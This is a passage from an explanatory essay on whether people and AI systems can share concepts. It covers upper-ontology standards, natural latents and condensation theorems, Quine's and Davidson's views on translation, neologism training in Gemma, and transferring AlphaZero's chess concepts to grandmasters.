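Other researchers tried to get independent groups to agree on the most general categories first. A top-level, or upper, ontology contains concepts such as "object", "process" and "quantity", which more specialised ontologies for medicine or engineering can build on. If two databases use the same upper ontology, each needs a mapping only to the shared concepts, not to the other database. An interlingua likewise lets translators map each language to one shared representation instead of to every other language.

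In May 2000 a group of engineers, philosophers and information scientists started a mailing list to write a Standard Upper Ontology. The engineering association IEEE approved the group as an official working group that December. The members expected the ontology to need 1,000 to 2,500 terms. Cyc already had a general ontology, but Niles and Pease, in *Towards a Standard Upper Ontology*, objected that Cycorp had published only a small part of it and that outsiders had not reviewed it properly. They proposed the Suggested Upper Merged Ontology (SUMO), which had 654 terms in July 2001.

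Niles and Pease built SUMO by merging ontologies that were free to use. Some concepts matched exactly. For example, some theories of parts and wholes start from "part of" and others from "overlaps", but either term can be used to define the other, since x is part of y if everything that overlaps x also overlaps y. Other concepts matched only partly. A "set" in one source behaved much like a "class" in another, except that a class was something like a natural kind, so SUMO kept both. Niles and Pease left out a category derived from the philosopher Charles Peirce, for anything that brings two other things into relation, because they saw little use for it in engineering. They admitted that such judgments were somewhat subjective.

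#### Objects and processes

The most heated debate was about whether objects and processes are different kinds of thing. An apple might be green in June and red in September. On the "3D" view, the whole apple is present in both months, and ripening is a process it goes through. On the "4D" view, the apple extends through time as well as space, much as a road extends through several towns. One part of the apple is in June and another is in September, and an apple differs from a process only in degree.

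The two sides can agree about everything anyone would observe in the orchard. But "the whole apple is here now" is true on the first view and false on the second, so one consistent theory cannot contain both views. Niles and Pease adopted the 3D view for SUMO because several of the theories they wanted to include already assumed it. They conceded that a single, consistent and comprehensive ontology might be unattainable. If so, they suggested, the group could keep SUMO at the top and offer incompatible theories as separate modules below it. Users would choose modules that were consistent with one another, much as in Lenat's solution for Cyc.

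The working group later took up a project that allowed for even more disagreement. Schoening (2004), in *MSO Ballot Results*, reported that 40 of the group's 70 voting members had voted to start work on a "multi-source ontology" and four had voted against. The ontology would record who had contributed each category or statement. Users could add corrections but could generally delete only their own entries.

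In March 2006 the developers of eight upper ontologies, including Lenat and Pease, met near Washington to find a way to connect their work. A week earlier, Pease had objected that he could see only three main ontologies, since some of the others were extensions of the same one, according to the minutes in Ontolog Forum's *UpperOntologySummit* (2006).

Obrst, Cassidy and colleagues (2006) list three options for relating upper ontologies in *The 2006 Upper Ontology Summit Joint Communiqué*: extracting a compatible subset, merging the ontologies, or writing mappings between them. They thought mappings were the most likely to succeed. Only some of the eight developers supported a common subset. The 3D and 4D views remained among the open questions, and all eight developers signed a statement that they expected multiple upper ontologies to exist "for the foreseeable future".

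#### What became a standard

SUMO did become part of a narrower standard, a set of ontologies for robotics and automation that includes a section on it (IEEE, 2015). IEEE moved that standard to inactive status in March 2026.

*Information technology — Top-level ontologies (TLO) — Part 1* (2021), a standard from the international bodies ISO and IEC, sets requirements for top-level ontologies. Developers must define their terms in ordinary language, express them in two formal languages and document how broad a range of subjects they cover, but the standard does not prescribe a set of categories. It also leaves open what a class is, using "class or type" because some communities use "class" for a set of things and others for the kind to which the things belong.

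More than one ontology can meet these requirements. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2021) describes one, Basic Formal Ontology, whose developer Barry Smith had signed the 2006 statement. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Top-level ontologies (TLO) — Part 4* (2023) covers another, TUpper. James Schoening, who chaired the original IEEE group, now chairs another that works on less general concepts. Its draft, IEEE's *Standard for Requirements for a Mid-Level Ontology and Extensions*, requires a mid-level ontology to conform to a top-level one.

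People can agree about everyday concepts even when they disagree about the most abstract ones. Obrst and colleagues thought that the most abstract concepts were especially hard to match because they are far from what people can see and touch. But they warned that the difficulty carries over to any specialised ontology that depends on those concepts. Two engineers may agree that an object is a pump. But if one database treats the pump as an object that someone repaired in May, and the other treats it as a series of stages before and after the repair, a program needs conversion rules to combine their records.

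## First view: shared concepts exist and can be learned

The developers of upper ontologies tried to agree on their categories by discussing them. A more optimistic view is that people and machines can reach much of this agreement without discussion, because the world has structure that every good predictor will find. A person and a neural network that both learn to predict the same surroundings should therefore end up with many matching concepts.

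### Two hypotheses about convergence

John Wentworth, an AI alignment theorist, calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis. His *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) divides it into a claim about the world and a claim about minds. The first is that most of the detail in a system makes no difference far away from it, so a short summary is enough. A pedestrian crossing the road needs to know where a car is and how fast it is coming, but not how the oil is moving in its engine. Such summaries are the objects and concepts people ordinarily use. The second claim is that many different kinds of mind will learn roughly the same summaries.

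In a set of slides, Wentworth argues that the claim about the world must hold fairly often, because otherwise science could not work the way it does. Wentworth and Lorell also argue from language, pointing out that babies can learn a word from a handful of examples. Someone who points at a dog and says "dog" might mean its fur, its left side, or the dog together with the lawn. A baby who learns the right meaning so quickly must have ruled out most possible meanings before hearing the word.

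*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) similarly proposes that neural networks trained on different tasks and kinds of data are converging on the same statistical model of reality. A photograph of an apple and the word "apple" both come from the same world, so a network that sees only images and one that sees only text can each learn something about that world. The pattern of similarities should match across the two networks, even if the numbers inside them differ. If the text network places "apple" nearer to "orange" than to "lorry", the image network should do the same with pictures.

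Huh and colleagues argue that this happens because many representations are good enough for one task but few are good enough for a thousand. As networks become larger and more general, they have fewer options left. In an idealised world, certain learners would all arrive at the same measure of similarity, called pointwise mutual information:

```
PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ]
```

If two events each occur in 10% of scenes, they should coincide in 1% of scenes by chance. If they coincide in 4%, the ratio is 4 and the PMI is 2 bits. Huh and colleagues call this analysis a starting point because it depends on several assumptions, and they accept that the match can only be as close as the data allow. For example, a photograph of an apple shows whether it is red or green, but the word "apple" does not.

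If this view is right, the interlingua projects failed because people wrote by hand what a program has to learn. Part of their history fits this explanation. The DLT team gave up its hand-written taxonomy and let a program work out from texts that "tea" and "coffee" are close in meaning. UNL's separate entries for "behavior" and "behaviour" came from how its compilers made their list. But DLT ended before anyone could test whether learned concepts would have been enough for a working service.

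### The natural latents theorem

Even if two networks have similar patterns overall, a concept in one may have no counterpart in the other. In 2025, Wentworth and Lorell proved a theorem that states when an observer can be sure that a counterpart exists.

Suppose two observers, Alice and Bob, model data that come in two parts, X₁ and X₂, such as the left and right halves of a photograph. Alice explains the data with a latent variable A and Bob with a latent variable B, each of which can include any number of quantities. The two models assign the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂, but A and B may look nothing alike.

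The theorem uses two conditions that a latent L can satisfy:

```
Mediation:    P(X₁, X₂ | L) = P(X₁ | L) · P(X₂ | L)
Redundancy:   L = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)
```

Mediation means that L accounts for all the dependence between the parts, so once an observer knows L, seeing one half of the photograph doesn't help predict the other. Redundancy means that an observer can work out L from either part alone, using some function f₁ for the first and f₂ for the second. For example, if a bicycle stretches across the photograph, either half shows its colour. A natural latent satisfies both conditions.

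#### Why a mediator determines whatever both parts reveal

The central step is to show that if B satisfies mediation and A satisfies redundancy, then B determines A. Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams that also keep track of approximation errors. When both conditions hold exactly, a short argument is enough:

1. Redundancy means that f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the data, so this is true in Bob's model as well.
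2. Fix any value b of Bob's latent. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent given b, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too.
3. Let p be the probability, given b, that f₁(X₁) equals some value a. Because f₂(X₂) is always the same, the probability that both equal a is also p. Because they are independent, it is p × p.
4. The equation p = p² holds only if p is 0 or 1. Given b, Alice's latent therefore has just one possible value.

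Intuitively, all the information that the two parts share has to pass through B. If both parts reveal the colour of the bicycle, B must contain that information.

#### Why translation requires a natural latent

Alice wants a guarantee that her latent A is a function of Bob's latent B, whatever B is, as long as it mediates. If A is natural, it satisfies redundancy, so the guarantee follows from the argument above.

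The redundancy condition is also necessary for Alice's guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, which mediates trivially because X₂ gives no further information about X₁ once he knows X₁. Alice's latent would then have to be a function of X₁ to be a function of Bob's. Bob could equally use X₂, so her latent must also be a function of X₂. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

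The theorem assumes that Alice's latent mediates. Without this assumption, she could choose a constant, such as "0" for every photograph, which Bob could always compute but which would contain no information about the photographs. If Bob's latent is natural too, the translation works in both directions, and the two latents contain exactly the same information.

Under the theorem, the two observers may still describe the world very differently. If one engineer thinks of an apple as a 3D object and another thinks of it as a 4D process, their latents need to match only for what both parts of the data reveal, such as the apple's variety.

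#### The approximate version

In practice, the conditions hold only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. Their bound is:

```
H(A | B) ≤ ε_med + 2 · ε_red
```

H(A | B) is the average uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains for someone who knows Bob's. The mediation error, ε_med, is the dependence between X₁ and X₂ that Bob's latent leaves unexplained. The redundancy error, ε_red, is the most uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains after seeing only one of the parts. If both errors are small, Bob's latent almost determines Alice's.

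The bound gets worse as the number of parts grows, so it helps to group the data. For 1,000 rolls of a die, Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating the first 500 as one part and the last 500 as the other, instead of treating each roll as its own part.

The theorem proves that a translation exists but does not provide one, so an engineer would still have to find B among a network's activations and work out the function that turns B into A. The theorem also does not show that minds use natural latents. *Natural Abstractions*, a critical review of Wentworth's research, likewise separates the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from the mathematical description of those abstractions.

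Wentworth and Lorell offer an informal reason to expect minds to use natural latents. Every mediator determines the natural latent, so the natural latent is the smallest mediator. If a system has to predict one part of the data from another and has limited room to carry information between them, it can save space by keeping only the natural latent.

### The temperature of a gas and the median of 1,000 coin flips

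For example, X₁ and X₂ could be the detailed states of two distant regions of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container, each region containing a great many molecules. A physicist can estimate the temperature very precisely from either region, so temperature nearly satisfies redundancy. Because the molecules move chaotically, once the physicist knows the temperature, the details of one region give almost no further information about the details of the other. Temperature therefore nearly satisfies mediation too.

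Suppose Bob has never heard of temperature. His model might record the speed of every molecule in the first region, or use a theory no human has thought of. As long as his latent explains why the two regions resemble each other, someone could compute the temperature from it, at least approximately.

Wentworth and Lorell also work through a numerical example. Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, counting tails as 0 and heads as 1, and records the median, which is the side that came up more often. She does the same with a second batch of 1,000 flips.

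The coin's bias mediates exactly between the batches, because the flips are independent once Carol knows the bias. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant, because she can compute it exactly from that batch and can usually guess it from the second. A coin that favours heads in one batch will probably favour heads in the other. She is in serious doubt only if the bias is close to one half.

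A batch of 1,000 flips reveals the bias to within about 0.03, so the doubtful range runs from about 0.47 to 0.53, or 6% of the possible biases. Within it, the median is roughly as uncertain as a fair coin flip, which is one bit, so the average uncertainty should be about 0.06 bits. The exact calculation gives 0.058. With a mediation error of zero, the theorem limits the uncertainty about the median to 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, for someone who knows the bias. For someone who knows neither the bias nor the flips, the uncertainty is a full bit.

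The translation works in only one direction. Someone who knows the bias can almost always state the median, but someone who knows only that most flips were heads cannot recover the bias. The median is not a natural latent because it does not mediate between the two batches. Even after Carol learns that most flips in the first batch were heads, knowing whether it had 510 heads or 900 would change her prediction for the second.

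### When natural latents exist

Some data have no useful natural latent. An exact one exists only if the same quantity can always be computed from either part of the data, and the parts are independent given that quantity. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) shows how easily noise breaks this condition. Suppose Alice and Bob each see one binary digit, and the two digits always match, so they share exactly one bit. If a random digit replaces Bob's 1% of the time, the digits still have 0.955 bits of mutual information, but Alice and Bob can no longer compute anything informative from them and be certain that their answers match.

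Useful natural latents are therefore nearly always approximate, and the two kinds of error trade off against each other. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) derives a rule that holds for any latent and any two views of the world:

```
r₁ + r₂ = [ I(L; X₁, X₂) − I(X₁; X₂) ] + ε_med
```

Here r₁ is the information the second view adds about L once the first is known, and r₂ is the same with the views exchanged. The bracket is the information L contains about both views together, minus the information the views share. If L contains more than the views share, or doesn't explain all of their agreement, one observer alone can't fully work out L.

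For example, suppose Bob's digit differs from Alice's 10% of the time. The digits share 0.531 bits, but the simplest latent that fully explains their agreement contains 0.873 bits. The difference, 0.342 bits, is the smallest total of r₁ and r₂ possible with an exact mediator.

The rule affects even the die of unknown bias, which Wentworth and Lorell use as an example of a natural latent. Alice and Bob each see a long run of rolls. The bias explains all the similarity between the runs, but seeing Bob's run would double Alice's sample and halve the variance of her estimate. This would give her another half a bit of information about the bias, however long the runs are. Half a bit is a small part of what a long run reveals about the bias, so for most purposes Alice and Bob still have the same concept, though they can't have exactly the same one.

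Everyday concepts may be approximate natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell imagine two sets of 1,000 dogs, chosen at random. An observer could estimate the general properties of dogs fairly well from either set, and once the observer knows those properties, studying one set reveals little more about the dogs in the other. The general properties are then an approximate natural latent, and could be what people learn when they learn the word "dog".

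Wentworth and Lorell started with a weaker form of redundancy, which lets a latent include private noise, such as a coin that only Alice has flipped. Bob can recover the latent's information about the data but not how the coin landed. They later thought they had proved that whenever a noisy natural latent exists, a noise-free one exists too. The proof had a fatal flaw, and the question is still open in general.

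### Agreement about the data

Alice and Bob also have to agree on how to divide the data into parts. Dividing the gas into two large regions works, but dividing it into single molecules does not, because one molecule's speed is weak evidence of the temperature. Demski notes in *Condensation* (2025) that dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame on them. This condition is easiest to meet when the data have obvious parts, such as two cameras or two minutes of video. People can then choose the division themselves, and the network doesn't have to use it internally.

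The other premise is that Alice and Bob make the same predictions, and the theorem can fail if their predictions differ even slightly. Wentworth and Lorell give a counterexample in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024). In their example, a cable carries a message of a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the output equals the input. Bob is almost certain that the cable is broken and the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's theory a probability of about 1 in 2⁵⁰, or one in a thousand trillion.

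Alice's and Bob's predictions are only about 50 bits apart by a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, because 50 bits of evidence would convince either of them of the other's theory. But Alice's natural latent is the whole message, while Bob's is empty because he thinks the input and output have nothing in common, so their latents differ by a million bits.

Describing Alice and Bob as nearly agreeing about the cable would be odd, so part of the problem may be the measure. Wentworth and Lorell considered a different measure. They also found a way to construct latents that keeps the difference within a limit, although the limit grows with the number of variables.

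### When a model predicts better than people do

An AI system worth overseeing will often predict better than its overseers, so the premise of equal predictions will often fail. The premise may still be nearly true in areas where people predict about as well as possible, such as predicting where a dropped cup will land. The theorem also covers only the data in question, and people and a model can disagree about everything else.

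When a model predicts better than people do, whether a human concept has a counterpart in the model's latents depends largely on whether the concept remains redundant under the better predictions. Wentworth and Lorell suggest judging both latents by a single distribution, such as the true one. Suppose a model predicts the molecules in a gas far better than any physicist. If it also predicts that thermometers at opposite ends of the container will agree, its latents still determine the temperature. But suppose the model accounts for a hidden heater at one end that the physicist has not noticed. It will then predict two different readings, and "the temperature of the gas" will no longer have a counterpart in its latents. A better translator would not help, because the physicist's concept is inadequate for this container.

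The redundancy condition causes trouble even when predictions agree. When the network predicts the second minute of a loading-bay video from the first, everything it carries over passes through its internal states, so under its own predictions those states mediate between the two minutes. If a van is plainly visible throughout, either minute is enough to tell that it is there, so the network's states must determine its presence. If the van spends both minutes behind a pillar, the pixels may not determine whether it is there, and then the theorem no longer guarantees that the network's states do. But this is when the guard most needs an answer. A reader made the same point in the online discussion of the theorem, noting that people often care about things that ordinary sensors do not determine.

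The guarantee is more useful for facts that people could check but have not. A guard who had found the right function could read the answer from the network's states instead of watching the video. But Wentworth and Lorell do not recommend trying this on current systems. A reply in the same discussion warned that anyone applying the theorem directly to language models is probably "very deeply confused", and described the work as part of an attempt to first develop a basic theory of agents.

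### Condensation

Natural latents deal with one shared variable at a time, while people's concepts build on one another. In 2025, Sam Eisenstat published his theory of condensation, which is meant to provide a similar guarantee for a whole system of concepts.

Demski explains the theory with an information desk whose clerks answer questions from notebooks. Each notebook has a tag for every question it helps to answer. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk then fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The only quantity to minimize is the total amount of text the clerk fetches.

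Suppose that the desk answers questions about two ferries. A full answer states whether the harbour is using its summer or winter timetable, which is the same for both ferries, and whether that ferry is on time. If each of these three facts is equally likely to go either way, each takes one bit to record. The clerks could organise them in several ways:

| Notebooks | Cost for one ferry | Cost for both ferries |
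|---|---|---|
| One per ferry, each including the timetable | 2 bits | 4 bits |
| One for everything | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| A shared one for the timetable and one for each ferry | 2 bits | 3 bits |
| Lowest possible cost | 2 bits | 3 bits |

Only the arrangement with a shared timetable notebook needs the fewest possible bits for every set of questions, which Eisenstat calls perfect condensation. Ordinary compression would not favour this arrangement, because a single notebook for everything also takes three bits. Storing the timetable separately is worthwhile because either one question or several might be asked.

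Eisenstat proved that any two perfect condensations of the same questions correspond. If a second desk organises its notebooks equally well, each notebook at the first desk, together with the more general ones above it, contains the same information as the corresponding notebooks at the second.

The two theories are closely related. In the ferry example, the timetable is also a natural latent, since either ferry's full answer reveals it and nothing else connects the two answers. *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) shows that a natural latent always yields a simple condensation and that the agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's. Condensation can also handle layered structure. In one of the paper's examples, 36 points form four clusters, and the clusters form two groups. A good condensation has separate latents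 for the centre of each cluster, the centre of each group and the shape that all the clusters share.

Perfect condensation has a requirement much like redundancy, though. It must be possible to work out what is in a shared notebook from any single answer that the notebook helps with. Demski adds that some data do not allow even approximately perfect condensation, and that the theory ignores how long the clerks need to compute an answer.

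*Research Directions in Condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) loosens the requirement so that working out a latent takes several observations. If the latents differ enough in which observations they affect, two good systems should still match one to one. Otherwise, each latent in one system corresponds to a small set of latents in the other. Eisenstat's example is a random walk, in which a walker steps left or right at random. If two systems record the walker's position at different moments, a few records from one are enough to estimate any record in the other fairly well. An overseer in a similar position would have to combine several of a model's variables to recover one human concept. Pictures are harder, because the latents for a tree and one of its branches may affect too many of the same points to be kept apart. Eisenstat sees reasons to think that many visual scenes do not allow this kind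 of condensation. The paper's clearest example of the loosened version uses sums of dice rolls, but Eisenstat describes it as somewhat artificial and is looking for more realistic ones.

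## Second view: no set of concepts is neutral

On a second view, no set of concepts is neutral, because each reflects some language, practice or purpose. A sailor, for example, has separate words for what a passenger calls ropes, because the sailor has to give orders about them. The theorems about natural latents and condensation apply once people have settled how to divide up the data or which questions to ask, and on this view nobody can make those choices neutrally. An interlingua is therefore one more language with its own bias, as the English headwords of the Universal Networking Language suggest. A network's concepts come from a training task that no human community shares, so some of them may have no human equivalent.

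If this view is right, neither a better list of concepts nor a learned one would have given the interlingua builders a neutral code. The best-known argument for it is about translation between human languages.

### Quine's field linguist

Quine (1960), in *Word and Object*, imagines a linguist among people whose language no outsider knows, with no related language to help. A rabbit runs past, someone says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit" as a guess. To test this guess, the linguist asks "Gavagai?" in many situations and notes whether people agree. The linguist even has to guess which of their words mean "yes" and "no".

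Suppose the guess passes every test, so that people agree to "Gavagai?" exactly when English speakers would agree to "Rabbit?". Quine argued that this still does not settle what the word refers to:

1. The only evidence about meaning is what people are disposed to say in circumstances that others can observe. Children learn their first language from the same evidence.
2. Whenever a rabbit is present, so are an undetached part of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life. People's answers to "Gavagai?" fit all three translations.
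3. Asking further questions does not help, because the linguist has to translate those too.
4. Two linguists could therefore write translation manuals that fit everything the speakers would ever say but are incompatible with each other.
5. Since no other facts bear on meaning, there is no fact about which manual is correct.

The third step answers the objection that the linguist could test whether "gavagai" means a whole rabbit by pointing to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A "yes" would seem to rule out rabbit parts. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that the expression the linguist translates as "is the same as" might mean "is part of the same rabbit as", in which case a "yes" would fit rabbit parts just as well. Philosophers still disagree about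 whether such adjustments can always rescue a rival translation.

The linguist Noam Chomsky objected to the last step because every scientific theory goes beyond its evidence, yet physicists do not conclude that there are no facts about electrons. Quine replied that translation has an additional problem, since two translators who accept the same complete theory of the physical world can still choose different manuals, and nothing in that theory makes either choice wrong.

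Quine also thought that whole sentences could have conflicting translations. Suppose two theories predict the same observations but disagree about what causes them. One translator could attribute the first theory to the speakers and another the second, so the same sentence would be true in one translation and false in the other. Translations can conflict less when a sentence is closely tied to what people can see or hear.

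*Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) discusses a less exotic case from Japanese. To say "five oxen", a Japanese speaker uses a numeral, a short word called a classifier, and a noun. On one analysis, the noun means "ox" and the classifier shows that the numeral counts animals. On another, the noun means "cattle" in general and the classifier works like "head" in "five head of cattle". A farmer who asked for five oxen would receive the same animals on either analysis, and Quine held that there was "no question of right and wrong" between them.

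Quine thought that translation was possible in practice. A linguist has a good reason to choose "rabbit" over "undetached rabbit part", because it makes conversation much easier. Quine denied only that the easier translation is uniquely correct.

### Two labellings of one network

The same argument applies to the network that predicts videos of a loading bay. One researcher labels an internal state "a van" and another state "the same van as before". A second researcher labels the first state "a momentary stage of a van" and the other "part of the same series of stages as before". Both labellings fit every prediction the network could make, but under the first the network represents lasting objects, and under the second it represents series of stages. This difference resembles the one between the 3D and 4D views that divided the developers of upper ontologies.

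This makes no difference to the guard, because both labellings give the same answer about whether the van is in the bay. The natural latents theorem also gives no reason to prefer one labelling over the other, since both contain the same information.

Other disagreements would matter to an overseer. Suppose a language model has a state that is active when it refuses a request. One researcher labels the state "this would cause harm" and another labels it "people would disapprove of this". Harm and disapproval nearly always occur together. If the model helps with something harmful that nobody disapproves of, the first researcher can keep the label by adding that the model did not believe the harm would happen. As in the gavagai case, the researcher keeps one part of the interpretation by changing another. Harm and disapproval are also harder to observe directly than vans, so Quine would expect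 more rival labels to fit the evidence.

However, researchers can look inside the model. Quine thought it would be inappropriate for a linguist to look inside a speaker's head, even if it were possible, because he wanted to know the usage that a society teaches, not one person's wiring. An overseer, though, wants to know how one particular network is wired. Researchers can record all its activations and also use activation patching, which means replacing an activation in one run with one from another run to see how the output changes.

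In the example, they could look for the state the model uses to answer factual questions about what is dangerous. If changing that state also changes the model's refusals, the result supports the label about harm. If it does not, the first researcher needs another adjustment to keep the label. Several such experiments could leave one simple interpretation and many contrived ones.

This would not refute Quine, who thought that translation remained indeterminate even given the whole truth about nature. No experiment of this kind can show whether a concept refers to vans or to series of van stages, because both labels imply the same result for every intervention. But many differences that matter to overseers concern how the model works, and internal evidence can help with those.

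### Kuhn's changing terms and Davidson's reply

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn raised a related problem in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He argued that when one scientific theory replaces another, many terms change meaning together. Before Copernicus, for example, a planet was a body that wandered among the fixed stars, so the sun and the moon were planets and the Earth was not. Afterwards a planet was a body that circled the sun, so the Earth became a planet, the sun stopped being one, and the moon became a satellite. Astronomers could not have changed the meaning of "planet" without reclassifying these bodies.

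Labelling a network's features one at a time can be misleading. If a feature is active for Mars, Venus, the sun and the moon, a researcher might label it "planet" and count the sun and moon as mistakes, even though the feature could belong to a consistent older astronomy in which both are planets. The researcher could only discover this by also examining the features for "star" and "Earth".

Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, attacked the idea that people could have fundamentally different systems of concepts. He took different conceptual schemes to correspond to languages that cannot be translated into each other, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)* (1998). If nobody could translate any of a supposed language, there would be no good reason to think it was a language.

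The harder case is a language that people can translate only in part. Suppose someone points at a dolphin and calls it a fish. The speaker may have a false belief about dolphins, or may use "fish" for any animal that lives in the sea. A listener can tell which only by assuming that they agree about most other things, such as that the dolphin is an animal and is in the water. Davidson concluded that people can recognise disagreement only against a background of shared belief, and that nothing could show that someone's whole scheme differed from ours.

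The example of the planets partly supports Davidson, since modern English was enough to explain the older concept. Kuhn later replied that learning a language is different from translating it. A historian can learn to use "planet" as astronomers did before Copernicus and then teach others to do so, although no modern word has the same meaning.

AI models may share a large background with people. Language models learn from human writing. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. Yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from its activations, so it is hard to argue that even AlphaZero's concepts are completely alien. Davidson's argument does not rule out the more modest claim that a model shares many concepts with people but also has some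 that people have not yet learned or named.

### New words for a model's concepts

Hewitt and colleagues defend this more modest claim in their 2025 paper on vocabulary, arguing that familiar words make researchers overestimate how well they understand a model. In 2017 OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", a single activation that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. The name suggests that the network has the human concept of sentiment. Hewitt and colleagues would give the activation a new name, so that people remember to look for differences from the human concept.

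Hewitt and colleagues also reply to the first view's prediction that larger models will converge on human concepts. They argue that the gap between AI and human concepts may have narrowed while models were approaching human ability, but will probably widen as models surpass it. Another objection is that existing words are enough, because a long description can express any new concept. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible, but think such descriptions would be too clumsy to combine with other words, whereas a single word like "house" lets English speakers form "houseboat" and "courthouse". Conceding that long descriptions may be enough weakens their claim that people cannot understand AI with existing words, since it makes new words more of a convenience than a necessity.

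#### How researchers train a new word

A language model reads each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary as a list of numbers called an embedding. To add a word, researchers create a new embedding, often by copying an unrelated word's embedding. They then write prompts such as "How do I get promoted? Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap. They pair each prompt with one response that shows the intended concept and one that does not.

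Training changes only the new embedding, until the word makes the first kind of response more likely. The model therefore behaves exactly as before on prompts that do not contain the word.

In one test, Hewitt and colleagues tried to train a word to mean "good" as measured by the scores Google's Gemma model gives. Gemma scored several of its own responses to each question, and the researchers trained the word on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Gemma then gave an average score of 3.8 out of 5 to responses requested as "extremely" good in this sense, and 3.2 to those requested as "extremely not" good. The word therefore worked with "not", although the two never appeared together in training. The difference is small, partly because Gemma gives most responses a 4.

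Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, ran a larger test. They trained words for seven concepts, including short answers, flattery and deliberately wrong answers, using 700 questions for each. They then measured how far each word moved Gemma from its usual behaviour towards the training examples:

```
share of gap closed = (score with new word − usual score)
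                      / (score of training examples − usual score)
```

For example, Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples for single-sentence answers averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98% of that gap. The seven new words closed 92% of their gaps on average, though the word for long answers closed only 36%.

The researchers also asked Gemma what each new word meant. They had another model summarise its replies, then put the summary into the prompt in place of the word. On average the summaries closed 83% of the gap, so Gemma could often describe a word usefully even though its training had included no definitions. The summaries worked less well for some words. A word that made Gemma use "like" very often closed 103% of the gap, but its summary closed only 32%.

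#### A word that only models understand

When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of the word for single-sentence answers, one of its suggestions was "lack". This seemed wrong, but they tried asking for "a lack answer" anyway, and the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The median for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not learned the new word, also fell, from 37 sentences to 4.

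Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym. This example is some of the best evidence for the second view, because it shows that an ordinary English word can affect models in a way English speakers would not expect. It is also a problem for natural language autoencoders, which encode activations in English, because a person would probably misread a description that used "lack" in this sense.

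The rest of the experiment is weaker evidence for that view. People already had words for flattery and short answers, so the results show that researchers can teach a model new names for human concepts, but not that the model had concepts without human names. The researchers came closer with a word for answers to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. But people did not learn from the test what such answers have in common.

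In these experiments the models could read the new words but not write them. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes a method that also trains the numbers a model uses to produce the word, and that uses more varied questions. If a model could use a new word in its own answers, that would be closer to the shared language that Hewitt and colleagues want.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

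People can also learn a concept without having a word for it. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked, and tried to teach people those concepts through examples.

#### Finding the concepts

AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations, guided by a neural network. For each position, the researchers compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with worse lines it had considered. They assumed that the preferred line contained more of some concept, or avoided it more successfully, and that a vector could represent this concept.

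A vector here is a list of weights, one for each number in an activation. The concept's score is the sum of each number multiplied by its weight. Suppose the activation is (2, 5, 1) in the preferred line and (2, 3, 4) in a worse one. The weights (0, 1, 0) give scores of 5 and 3, so they separate the two lines using only the second number. The researchers looked for weights that separated the lines at every step, with as few non-zero weights as possible. In the layer they mainly studied, each activation contained 16,384 numbers.

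To find advanced concepts, they used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. They then applied two filters:

- **Teachability.** The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on less than 20% of the positions for a concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. Learning from them had to help more than learning from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
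- **Novelty.** The researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its vector more accurately from the activations for AlphaZero's games. This removed another 27.1% of those that remained.

Fewer than 2% of the original concepts passed both filters. Passing the second filter is only indirect evidence that a concept was new to people. It means that AlphaZero's games represented the concept better than the sampled human games did, but grandmasters may understand ideas they rarely play.

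#### What the grandmasters learned

The participants were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to the preprint by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. Each worked on three or four concepts. For each concept, they tried a set of puzzles, saw AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried a new set. Each set usually had four puzzles. The researchers did not name or describe the concepts, and they counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

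| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

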